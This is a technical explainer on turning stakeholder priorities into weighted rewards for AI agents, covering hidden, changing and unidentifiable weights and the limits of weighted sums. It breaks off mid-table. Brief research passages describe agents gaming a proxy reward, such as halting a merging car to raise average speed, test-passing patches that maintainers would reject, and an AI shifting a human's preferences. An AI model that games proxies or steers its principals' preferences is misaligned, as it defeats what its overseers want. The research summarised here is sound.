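# Encoding stakeholder preferences as weights in an AI agent's reward: hidden and changing preferences

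## Turning a stakeholder's priorities into a reward: the basic model

An AI agent that manages work on someone's behalf has to balance conflicting aims. For example, a report can rarely be produced cheaply, quickly and well all at once. A common way to specify the balance is to give each aim a weight for its importance, score the work on each aim, multiply each score by its weight, and add the results to get the agent's reward. The stakeholder is the person or group whose priorities the weights represent. The reward serves the stakeholder only if the agent has the right weights, the scores measure what they should, and the stakeholder's priorities stay the same.

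The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent as a system that acts on an environment, receives an observation, updates its internal state and acts again. Its policy is the rule that turns the internal state into the next action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of those numbers. For an agent that manages office work, the environment is the files, budget, colleagues and calendar. A policy might be to get a first draft from the cheapest worker and pay for a review only if the draft fails a check.

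The reward must be a single number even when the stakeholder cares about several things, called objectives. Combining the scores on these objectives into one number is called scalarisation. For example, *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) scores automatically assembled chains of language-model calls on five objectives: accuracy, cost, latency, robustness and consistency. It defines a user's preference as a vector of weights over the five, and flips the sign of cost and latency so that a higher score is always better.

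For example, suppose an agent must choose among three plans for producing a report. Each plan has separate scores between 0 and 1 for cheapness, speed and quality, and the stakeholder's weights for these are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3.

| Plan | Cheapness | Speed | Quality | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

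Plan A's total is 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so the agent picks A and the stakeholder gets a cheap, fast and rather poor report. Without weights, the agent would have no basis for choosing, because no plan in the table beats another on all three counts and none satisfies an instruction to be "cheap, fast and good".

If the principal (the one who delegates the work) does not settle the trade-off, somebody else will. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the usual practice: an engineer guesses at a reward, trains the agent, looks at what it does, and adjusts the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. They object that this puts the decision with the engineer, who may know little about what the reservoir authority or the hospital wants, and that it is half blind, since the engineer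 sees only the policies that the guessed rewards happen to produce. Nor do weights act like a dial. In the example, raising the weight on quality from 0.3 to 0.5, with the rest split evenly, changes nothing: A still wins with 0.55 against 0.50 for each of the others. At 0.6 the agent jumps to C, and quality goes from 0.2 to 0.9 in one step. (No weights at all would make it choose B.)

Leaving an objective out is worse than weighting it badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a principal who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that if the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower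 it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so it would not yet have finished optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is not always a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. But a principal who wants a readable report and mentions only price and deadline has, in effect, set the weight on readability to zero.

### The workflow as a stochastic game

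Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, combine these pieces in a formal model of a whole project. The central manager agent breaks a goal into tasks, assigns them to human and AI workers, watches progress and reports to a stakeholder. They model its situation as a partially observable stochastic game. A game here is any situation in which several decision-makers act and each one's result depends on what the others do. This one is stochastic because chance plays a part, so the same worker may finish the same task in two hours or in five, and partially observable because no player sees everything.

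At each step all the players act, and a transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state and of what each player then observes. The state is a complete snapshot of the project, written (G, W, C, X, U):

- G is the graph of tasks, with the status and owner of each and the links that show which must wait for which.
- W is the set of workers, with their skills, availability and cost rates.
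- C is the record of messages among the players.
- X is the collection of documents, code and other products so far.
- U is the stakeholder's set of preference weights for how tasks get done, for example on cost, speed and quality.

U is part of the state, which players see only partially, so the manager may see all, some or none of U. Masters and colleagues expect the manager to see the task graph, the data on workers and the chat history, but perhaps not the stakeholder's preferences or the contents of the products. U can also change, since the state changes from step to step. Masters and colleagues point out that a stakeholder may re-rank cost, latency and quality mid-project.

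U enters the manager's reward as one part among several. The manager earns a reward for completing the workflow. To this the designer can add measures of time, cost and quality, weighted according to U. Broken constraints bring penalties, large ones for hard constraints that must always hold and smaller ones for soft constraints. Masters and colleagues describe this in words and leave the exact form open. One simple way to write it is:

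reward = completion reward + (w₁ × cheapness + w₂ × speed + w₃ × quality) − penalties

The relative size of the reward's parts matters as much as the weights. Suppose completion is worth 10 points and the weighted part runs from 0 to 1. An agent that maximises the total will accept any loss on the stakeholder's priorities in exchange for a rise of more than ten percentage points in the chance of finishing. The weights affect the choice only between plans that are about equally likely to finish and that break no serious rule. Even if the stakeholder specifies U carefully, the agent still needs to know how much U counts relative to completion.

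Manager Agent Gym, the simulator that accompanies the model, also uses the weighted part of the reward as a separate measure of performance, which Masters and colleagues call preference alignment. It is the sum of each weight times a score from a rubric (a list of checkable criteria), with every score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rescaling matters because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Their example for legal work gives governance 35 per cent, compliance 25, quality 20, and speed and cost 10 each. The simulator's stakeholder is a program, so nobody had to get these weights from a person. Even so, the managers they tested, which were built on OpenAI's GPT-5, struggled to meet goals, constraints and deadlines together.

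The model can represent the stakeholder in two ways. In the more general version, the stakeholder is a player with its own observations, actions and reward, who can check on the project, write to the manager and revise U. In the simpler version, the stakeholder takes no actions, and changes in U are part of the transition rule, as the weather would be in a model of a building site. The choice affects what the manager can do about not knowing U. If the stakeholder is a player, the manager can negotiate with it or ask it questions, and the answers depend on what the stakeholder has seen. In the simpler version, the manager can only track U from any signals in its observations.

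Research on assistance games shows how close the two versions can be. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the human knows the reward's parameters at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets such a game in a Minecraft-like world, where the assistant helps to build a house it has never seen and has to infer the design from the human's actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. The paper relies on an earlier result that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant becomes a single-agent problem with incomplete information. By the same reasoning, we can model a stakeholder who follows a fixed script as part of the environment without loss. We have to model the stakeholder as a player when they adapt to the agent, for example by exaggerating the importance of quality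 after a few sloppy drafts. The assistance game is narrower than the model of Masters and colleagues in one respect, because its hidden parameters stay fixed for the whole episode, whereas U may change.

### Hidden weights, bad measures and changing weights

Suppose the agent has chosen plan A and the stakeholder is unhappy with the report. Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 now express what the stakeholder wants, and under them A is worth 0.48, B 0.50 and C 0.58. By acting on the wrong weights, the agent chose a plan worth 0.10 less than C, the best option. Decision theorists call this difference regret.

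The agent could have made that choice for several reasons. It may not have known the weights and guessed 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. It may have known the right weights but relied on an automatic check that gave plan A a quality score of 0.7 instead of 0.2, which lifts A's total to 0.78. Or 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 may have been correct at the time, and the stakeholder's priorities changed afterwards. The agent picks A in all three cases, so an observer cannot tell from the choice alone what went wrong. The remedies differ. Asking about priorities would have corrected the bad guess but not the faulty check, and it would have helped with the change of priorities only if the agent had asked again later.

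Outside the laboratory, the weights are usually hidden. Lu and colleagues note that people rarely know the right weighting in advance, so their system prepares a range of workflows from which a user can choose once a preference is known. This postpones the question of where the preference comes from. *ARCANE* (2025) addresses that question with a manager that must learn a stakeholder's hidden utility (how good the stakeholder considers an outcome to be) through interaction. Even stated weights may be misleading. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) distinguishes the weights that define the task at a given moment from the weights the agent receives, and treats the received weights as a possibly noisy, delayed or incomplete reading of the true ones.

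Evidence about hidden weights compares what an agent believes the stakeholder wants with what the stakeholder does want. Theorems can establish whether the available choices could ever determine the weights. Studies of people can compare the weights they state with the options they pick, and experiments can withhold the weights from an agent and measure how much it recovers by asking or watching. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true weights and can compute the agent's error exactly. With a real person, the experimenter can check the agent's estimate only against further choices and statements. Experiments that give the agent the weights test whether it can follow them, but not whether it could have learned them itself.

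Poor measurement is a fault in the scores, not the weights. The agent optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the stakeholder cares about, and the two can diverge. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish this from misweighting, in which the proxy has the right objectives but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, a different quantity stands in for the concept, as when average vehicle speed replaces average commuting time. In an error of scope, the measure covers only part of the relevant domain, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto side streets. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. When the proxy was average speed, larger networks learned to halt a car that was waiting to merge,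 so that the more numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did commuting time, because the halted car never reached its destination. Knowing better how much the city values traffic flow would not have fixed that fault.

By their count, true reward fell in one of the four misweighted cases and in four of the five where the measure itself was wrong. Nine hand-built cases are too few to support a general rate, and whether a reward was harmful could change with longer training. In the Atari game, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement lowered the true score once training ran long enough.

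To detect a bad measure, someone has to compare it with an independent judgement of the same work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this comparison for software in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real programming issues with automatic tests, and passing the tests is a natural proxy for quality. Four maintainers from three of the software projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their own decisions, and their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the pass rate. Some patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model dated from late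 2025, so the gap does not measure what current agents can do. It does show that an agent could have had a perfect weight on quality and still have pursued the wrong thing. The study did not measure the weight itself, since nobody asked the maintainers how much quality they would give up for speed.

Changing weights are easy to mistake for hidden ones, because each change leaves the agent ignorant of the weights again. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the two by what the agent has already seen. An agent that plans while it works knows the weights of earlier steps but not the next set. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent whose record of a user's preferences is incomplete from one whose record is out of date. A change in priorities also differs from a change in the world, since, as Hayes and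 colleagues stress, the problem can stay exactly the same while the stakeholder's view of it shifts. Bui and Huynh model this by holding the environment fixed and making each new set of weights a blend of the old set and a fresh random draw. With a blending rate of 0.1, a quality weight of 0.3 and a draw of 0.6 give a weight of 0.33 at the next step (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6).

That formula doesn't include the agent's actions, so it describes only drift, a change that would have happened anyway. The model of Masters and colleagues also allows influence, because its transition rule takes the players' actions as an input and U is part of what it updates. A manager's reports or delays could therefore shift the stakeholder's priorities. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes that possibility explicit, with a decision model in which the human's reward function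 can change and the AI can affect how it changes.

Only repeated observation of the same stakeholder can reveal a change in preferences. Telling drift from the agent's influence also requires a comparison with similar people who worked without the agent or with one that behaved differently. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that people's preferences can shift while they label a long series of examples, so repeated measurement may itself cause some of the change it records. Different answers may also reflect inconsistency rather than a change in preferences. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68 per cent of 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted.

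## Theory: what a weighted sum can and cannot express

Suppose the agent knows the stakeholder's weights, the weights do not change, and every score measures what it should. The agent can still choose a plan the stakeholder would have rejected, because a weighted sum can represent only some kinds of preference. It implies that a gain on one objective can always make up for a loss on another, at a fixed rate, however good or bad the plan already is.

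### Weights as exchange rates

Hayes and colleagues define a weight as the amount one unit of an objective adds to the total, so the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. The earlier example put weights of 0.35 on cheapness and 0.3 on quality. Suppose cheapness falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the price rises from zero to $10,000. Raising quality by 0.1 then adds 0.03 to the total, the same as cutting the price by about $857. A stakeholder who accepts these weights has agreed to pay up to about $857 for that much extra quality, even if nobody explained this to them.

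The rate at which a weighted sum trades one objective for another depends on the scale of each score as well as on the weights. With a weight of 0.3 on cost, a saving of $100 adds 0.03 to the reward if the cost scale covers $1,000, and 0.003 if it covers $10,000. A stakeholder's weight of 30 per cent on cost therefore doesn't determine the value of a saving until someone fixes the range of the scale.

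Changing a range can even reverse a choice. Let plans A, B and C cost $1,000, $5,000 and $9,000, which gives the cheapness scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 used before, and let the weights be 0.25 on cheapness, 0.25 on speed and 0.5 on quality. Plan A wins with 0.55. Now a designer who expects bigger jobs stretches the cost scale to $20,000. The cheapness scores become 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and C wins with 0.61 against 0.56 for A, although every price and every weight is the same as before. To keep the old exchange rate, the designer would have had to double the weight on cheapness relative to the other two. A sensible question about weights therefore mentions the ranges: how much is it worth to go from the bottom of this scale to the top, compared with doing the same on that one? (People often adjust their answers too little when the ranges change.)

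*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows how a designer can allow for scale. It trains search agents, language models that look things up before answering, on an answer score plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving the right material. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so retrieval adds at most 0.25 and a fully correct answer always outranks a fully wrong one. Better retrieval can still reverse the order of two answers whose scores differ by less than 0.25. If the retrieval score were a raw count of useful documents, the same weight would let five documents outweigh a correct answer.

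### The plan that no weights select

In the earlier example, plan A is cheap and fast but low-quality, plan C is high-quality but expensive and slow, and plan B scores 0.5 on every objective. B is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan beats it on one objective without losing on another, but no set of weights makes an agent choose it.

Let q be the weight on quality. The remaining 1 − q goes to cheapness and speed, and because each plan has the same score on both, the split between them makes no difference. The totals are:

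- A: 0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.9 − 0.7q
- B: 0.5(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.5
- C: 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.1 + 0.8q

As q rises, A's total falls and C's rises. They tie at q = 8/15, where each is about 0.527. A's total is above that at any lower q, and C's is above it at any higher q, so the better of the two always beats B's 0.5. B would need a quality score above 0.55 to win at any q, and even with 0.6 it would win only for q between 0.5 and about 0.57.

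A stakeholder can reasonably prefer B. Someone who wants the cheapest option with a quality of at least 0.4 rules out A because its quality is too low, and chooses B over C because B is cheaper.

A plot of the three plans, with cheapness on one axis and quality on the other, shows why. For given weights, all points with the same total lie on a straight line, and higher totals lie on parallel lines further out. The agent chooses the last plan that the line touches as it moves outwards. The straight edge from A to C lies outside B, so the line always passes B before it reaches the last plan. The options that the line can touch last, for some choice of weights, make up what *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* calls the convex hull. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems with several objectives, calls Pareto-optimal points like B "unsupported"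 and warns that weighted sums can miss them when the options are discrete. According to *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), the same limit applies to training a language model on several rewards with fixed weights.

How much the choice of weights matters depends on the options. *Harmony Harness* (2026) searches for better harnesses, the software around a model that turns it into an agent, and scores them on two objectives. On one benchmark, only two harnesses were Pareto-optimal in the early rounds. By the last round, a single harness was best on both objectives, so a weighted sum with any positive weights would have ranked it first.

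A defender of weights can also reply that the agent need not stick to one plan. If it alternates between A and C over many reports, it averages 0.5 on cheapness, 0.5 on speed and 0.55 on quality, which beats B. More generally, the averages an agent can achieve form a convex set if it may choose at random among policies, a result that *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) uses. B then lies inside the set and is no longer Pareto-optimal. This is a good answer for a firm that produces thousands of routine summaries, but not for a stakeholder who needs only one report and will get either A or C, not the average.

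Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish two things a stakeholder might care about. A company that processes many videos a day may care about the utility of its average result, whereas a patient who will have a treatment once cares about the expected utility of that one result. The two are always equal under a weighted sum, but not under the threshold rule. If quality must reach 0.4 on average, the cheapest policy is to use A five times in seven and C twice, which gives an average cheapness of about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for B. But if every report must reach 0.4, that policy fails five times in seven, and B is the right choice.

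### When adding up is justified

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard treatment of when an additive score can represent someone's preferences. When outcomes are known for certain and there are at least three objectives, the main condition is preferential independence, which means that the trade-offs a person makes among some of the objectives don't depend on the levels of the others. Suppose a stakeholder would pay $500 to get a good report a day earlier but nothing to get a useless one a day earlier. The trade-off between money and speed then depends on the report's quality, so no additive score can represent the stakeholder's preferences.

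When outcomes are uncertain, a weighted sum requires a stronger condition, called additive independence. A person's preferences among gambles must depend only on the chances for each objective taken separately, and not on which results occur together. For example, one coin toss might yield either a good, fast report or a poor, slow one, while another yields either a good, slow report or a poor, fast one. Both offer an even chance of good quality and an even chance of speed, so a stakeholder with an additive utility must be indifferent between them. A stakeholder who mainly wants to avoid a report that is both poor and slow will choose the second toss, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

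The two conditions justify adding up the value of each score to the stakeholder, not the raw scores, and value need not rise in a straight line with the score. If the stakeholder finds a quality of 0.5 almost good enough and values it at 0.8, while valuing 0.2 and 0.9 at face value, B's total becomes 0.5 + 0.3q and B wins for every quality weight between 0.4 and 0.8. So part of the trouble with B comes from assuming that value rises in a straight line, not from the adding. Changing units would not have fixed this, because stretching an axis evenly leaves B on the same side of the line between A and C. The designer has to find out how value rises along each scale, which takes many more questions than asking for three weights.

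### Thresholds, priorities and worst cases

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines several alternative rules for cases where addition does not fit, and B is the best option in the example under most of them.

| Rule | What the agent does | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, then one objective | Requires quality of at least 0.4, then takes the cheapest plan | B |
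| Number of thresholds met | Sets a target of 0.4 on each objective and counts the targets met | B |
| Worst objective | Compares plans by their lowest score | B |
| Lexicographic order, quality first | Takes the best quality and uses the other objectives only to break ties | C |
| Lexicographic order, cheapness first | Takes the cheapest and uses the other objectives only to break ties | A |

Each rule has its own unattractive consequences. Under the worst-objective rule, a plan that scores 0.51 on all three objectives beats one that scores 0.5 on cheapness and perfectly on the other two. Under the threshold rule, quality just below 0.4 disqualifies a bargain, and quality far above 0.4 gives a plan no further advantage. Under a lexicographic order that puts quality first, a plan with slightly higher quality wins no matter how much more it costs.

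The rules also differ in whether they need a common scale for the objectives. To apply the worst-objective rule, the designer must decide that 0.5 on speed is as bad as 0.5 on quality, which is the same kind of comparison that weights require. The weighted Tchebycheff rule in *Harmony Harness* also requires this comparison. It picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest, and can reach options that a weighted sum misses. A threshold or a lexicographic order needs no common scale, so a stakeholder can state a minimum quality without knowing what quality is worth in dollars.

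A weight can sometimes replace a hard constraint. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) considers a chain of language models and chooses how long each model's output should be. It maximises the probability that every model produces acceptable work, subject to limits on total time and cost. At the best allocation, adding one token (a word or piece of a word) to any model's output would raise the logarithm of reliability by the same amount, called the shadow price of a token. A designer who replaced the limits with a weight, by charging this price for every token, would get the same allocation. But the price changes with the budget. A stakeholder with a fixed budget therefore has no fixed weight on cost, and weights learned on a project with a large budget would be wrong for one with a small budget.

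The equivalence also relies on options that vary smoothly with diminishing returns. With only A, B and C, the shadow price of an average quality of 0.4 is the exchange rate at which A and C tie. At that rate every mixture of A and C has the same total, so the weights give the agent no reason to use A five times in seven rather than every time. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) states more generally that a constrained goal may have only a randomised solution, whereas for any single reward at least one of the best policies is non-random.

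### Is a single number enough?

These limits are part of a wider dispute about whether one number can represent everything an agent should pursue. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They hold that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and they regard methods built for several objectives as solutions to a special case.

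Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a linear weighting can never favour some of the best trade-offs, as with plan B, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. They answer the charge of special pleading by arguing that a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists are more general. They add that an agent that has kept separate records for cost, speed and quality can switch to new weights almost at once, whereas an agent that saw only the total has to learn again.

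The two sides partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether maximising some reward would make an agent intelligent, and they expressly separate this from the claim that rewards can represent all goals. Someone who delegates work needs to know whether a reward can represent what they want. Vamplew and colleagues have the better case on that question, although a weighted sum can express a lexicographic order in some cases. If scores come in steps of 0.1 and the agent chooses among definite plans, a quality weight above 10/11 guarantees that one step of quality outweighs everything else. No finite weight is large enough when scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

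Some preferences cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action and not on what happened earlier. Suppose a stakeholder accepts British or American spelling in a two-chapter report as long as both chapters match. If the agent earns a separate reward for each chapter's spelling, the two consistent reports together earn the same total as the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent reports cannot both beat both inconsistent ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that, under each of three definitions of a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction provided it always goes in the same one. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or shows that none exists.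 They applied it to random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in almost every condition they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The usual remedy is to include the missing history, such as the spelling of chapter one, in the description of the current situation.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for combining objectives, then a weighted sum of the objectives' own rewards does too. Therefore, no Markov reward can reproduce the rules in the table, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets the threshold. Under the worst-objective rule, for instance, the best next step depends on which objective has so far fallen behind, and a Markov reward does not depend on that.

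The theorem is about ranking every policy, good and bad. Skalse and Abate note that for any single non-random policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal, but a designer can build that reward only after deciding which policy is right. They also accept that if a task branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, the designer can reward the finished result by any formula, but they object that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment and would not carry over to another one. The objection is weaker when someone grades the agent's work at the end, because the grader needs only the final scores and can apply a threshold to them. Even then, a grade for each job cannot express a requirement on the average over many jobs.

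*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains why by identifying the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent a preference. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over time. One of the four, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. A constraint on averages violates this axiom. Suppose average quality must be at least 0.4 and the stakeholder prefers B to A. If each is mixed half and half with C, the A mixture has a quality of 0.55 and the B mixture 0.7. Both now meet the requirement, so the stakeholder prefers the A mixture because it is cheaper. Before using a reward, the designer has to give up either the constraint as irrational or the axiom as too strict for this stakeholder.

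### Weights across several stakeholders

If a report has to satisfy both a finance director and an editor, the obvious extension is to weight each person's utility and add the results. A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. As Skalse and Abate state them, the conditions are that each member and the group as a whole judge gambles by the expected value of a utility function, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is.

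Each assumption excludes something a group might reasonably want. If the group considers A and C equally good, it must also be indifferent between picking one outright and tossing a coin, even if its members think the coin is fairer. The assumptions also allow zero weights, which ignore a member's preferences, and negative weights, which count those preferences against the member. Ruling out negative weights requires the further assumption that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do.

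The theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine their values. Suppose the finance director's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the editor's are 0, 0.6 and 1. With equal weights, B wins with 1.1 against 1 for each of the others. If the editor's utilities are multiplied by ten, the editor would still make the same choices, including choices among gambles, but C wins with 10. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that two utility functions can represent the same preferences while assigning arbitrarily different numbers to the same outcome. This is harmless for one person, but when utilities are added across people, their relative size affects which option wins, and no record of each person's own choices can reveal that relative size.

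Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 is a substantive judgement, though it looks neutral. It treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to each person, even if the finance director hardly cares which plan wins. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes a long-running debate over whether utility measures welfare that can be compared between people or only represents each individual's ranking. On the second view, the weights between the finance director and the editor have to come from an agreement or from whoever has authority over the project.

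### People who cannot rank the options

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single person always has a complete ranking. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and yet not find the two equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people have such gaps. A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from a tie. If a stakeholder found plans A and C exactly equal, taking $10 off the price of A would make them prefer A. If they still cannot choose after the discount, they have a gap. A single set of weights cannot represent a gap, because it ranks or ties every pair of options.

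The natural reply is to use a set of weight vectors and count one plan as better only when every vector ranks it higher. Suppose the quality weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, A beats C by 0.62 to 0.42, and at 0.6, C beats A by 0.58 to 0.48. Neither plan counts as better, and adding 0.01 to each of A's scores does not change that. If the stakeholder's answers narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.5, A beats both other plans at every weight in the range, and the agent can act without knowing the exact weight.

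Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, apply a related idea to learning from comparisons. Their model lets a person prefer one option, call the two equal, or call them incomparable. It represents the person by several utilities, and a preference is clear when one option is better on all of them. They criticise the common practice of discarding pairs that people decline to rank, since those pairs show where the objectives conflict. However, they prove that no model meeting their basic requirements keeps the convexity that rules out false optima when fitting a model to data.

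If the quality weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, whether an agent may choose plan B depends on which test it applies. Neither A nor C beats B at every weight in that range, so an agent that compares plans in pairs may choose B. But at each weight either A or C beats B, so an agent that accepts only plans that are best at some weight in the range must reject it. The stakeholder's weights do not determine which test the agent should apply, so someone has to decide.

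Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend utilities with several components or with ranges in place of single values, so they would accept much of the reply. They still object that even a better utility leaves out the reasons behind a trade-off. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each value, then weighs the values against one another as far as the context allows, and finally decides using a ranking that may still have gaps. On this view, the second stage produces the weights, and a stakeholder may not have any until a particular choice forces them to work out what they would give up.

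## Theory: what an agent can learn about weights it cannot see

Suppose a weighted sum with fixed weights expresses the stakeholder's preferences well. The agent still cannot see the weights, but it can watch what the stakeholder chooses and work out which weights would make those choices likely.

### Inferring a weight from a choice

Suppose the quality weight is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and cheapness and speed split the rest evenly. The stakeholder chooses between plan A, which is cheap, fast and poor, and plan C, which is good but expensive and slow. At a quality weight of 0.3, A is worth 0.69 and C is worth 0.34. At 0.7, A is worth 0.41 and C is worth 0.66.

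If the stakeholder never made mistakes, a single choice would reveal the weight. Since people do make them, the agent needs a rule for how often to expect them. Most work on learning rewards uses the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its value. The number β stands for reliability: at β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person becomes certain to choose the better option. With two options the rule is:

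P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of C)))

Take β = 5. If the quality weight is 0.3, A is ahead by 0.35, and the chance of choosing it is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.75)), or about 0.85. If the weight is 0.7, A is behind by 0.25 and the chance is about 0.22. Now the agent sees the stakeholder choose A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the weight is 0.3 becomes:

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.22) ≈ 0.79

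A choice of C would instead have raised the probability of 0.7 to 0.84. A second choice of A takes the probability of 0.3 to about 0.94, provided the errors in the two choices are independent. (Someone who misread the price list once will probably misread it again.)

The result depends heavily on β. The same choice of A raises the probability of 0.3 to only 0.57 with β = 1, but to 0.99 with β = 20. An agent that overrates the stakeholder's reliability will therefore become confident too soon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the rule allows only for random slips, whereas people also make systematic errors, such as giving losses too much importance.

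### Weights that no choice can separate

The weights on cheapness and speed are not identifiable from choices among these three plans, because shifting weight from one to the other does not change any plan's total. Even if the agent knows that the quality weight is 0.3, it cannot learn how the remaining 0.7 is divided, however often the stakeholder chooses among the plans.

This ignorance does no harm while A, B and C are the only plans. But suppose a new contractor offers plan D, which scores 0.9 for cheapness, 0.1 for speed and 0.9 for quality. If cheapness and speed each have a weight of 0.35, D scores 0.62 overall and A scores 0.69, so A is better. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.1, D scores 0.82 and A still scores 0.69, so D is better. Choices between A and D would supply the missing information, because the two plans cost the same and differ in speed and quality.

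Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat this problem in general. For each kind of evidence, they work out which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, even if the data were unlimited. They then ask whether the differences among those functions matter for the intended use. They also prove that if actions have different consequences in the environment where the agent works than in the one where it learned, some kinds of evidence leave the reward in the new environment essentially unconstrained. Their results suggest collecting evidence in several environments, as with plan D, or combining kinds of evidence with different gaps.

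Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, and its early researchers already knew that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell chose among the candidates by taking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This method gives a definite answer, but the behaviour does not show that the answer is right.

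Error-free choices reveal little about how much someone cares. A stakeholder who never errs and picks A over C reveals only that the quality weight is below 8/15. A stakeholder who follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β of 5 and picks A 85 per cent of the time reveals that the weight is 0.3, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the difference in reward between the two options. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen, while noiseless comparisons show only how those stretches rank. The result requires unlimited data and errors that follow the assumed rule exactly.

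Some methods avoid the problem by supplying the weights. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the labeller a set of weights along with each pair of behaviours and ask which is better under those weights. The agent then learns how to score each objective, but not which weights the labeller would have chosen.

### When the stakeholder's errors are unknown too

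In practice the agent does not know β. Each stakeholder in this table chooses A over C about 85 per cent of the time.

| Stakeholder | β | Quality weight | Chooses A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | about 0.42 | 75% |
| Less careful | 5 | 0.30 | 72% |
| Contrary, tends to pick the worse plan | −5 | about 0.77 | 66% |

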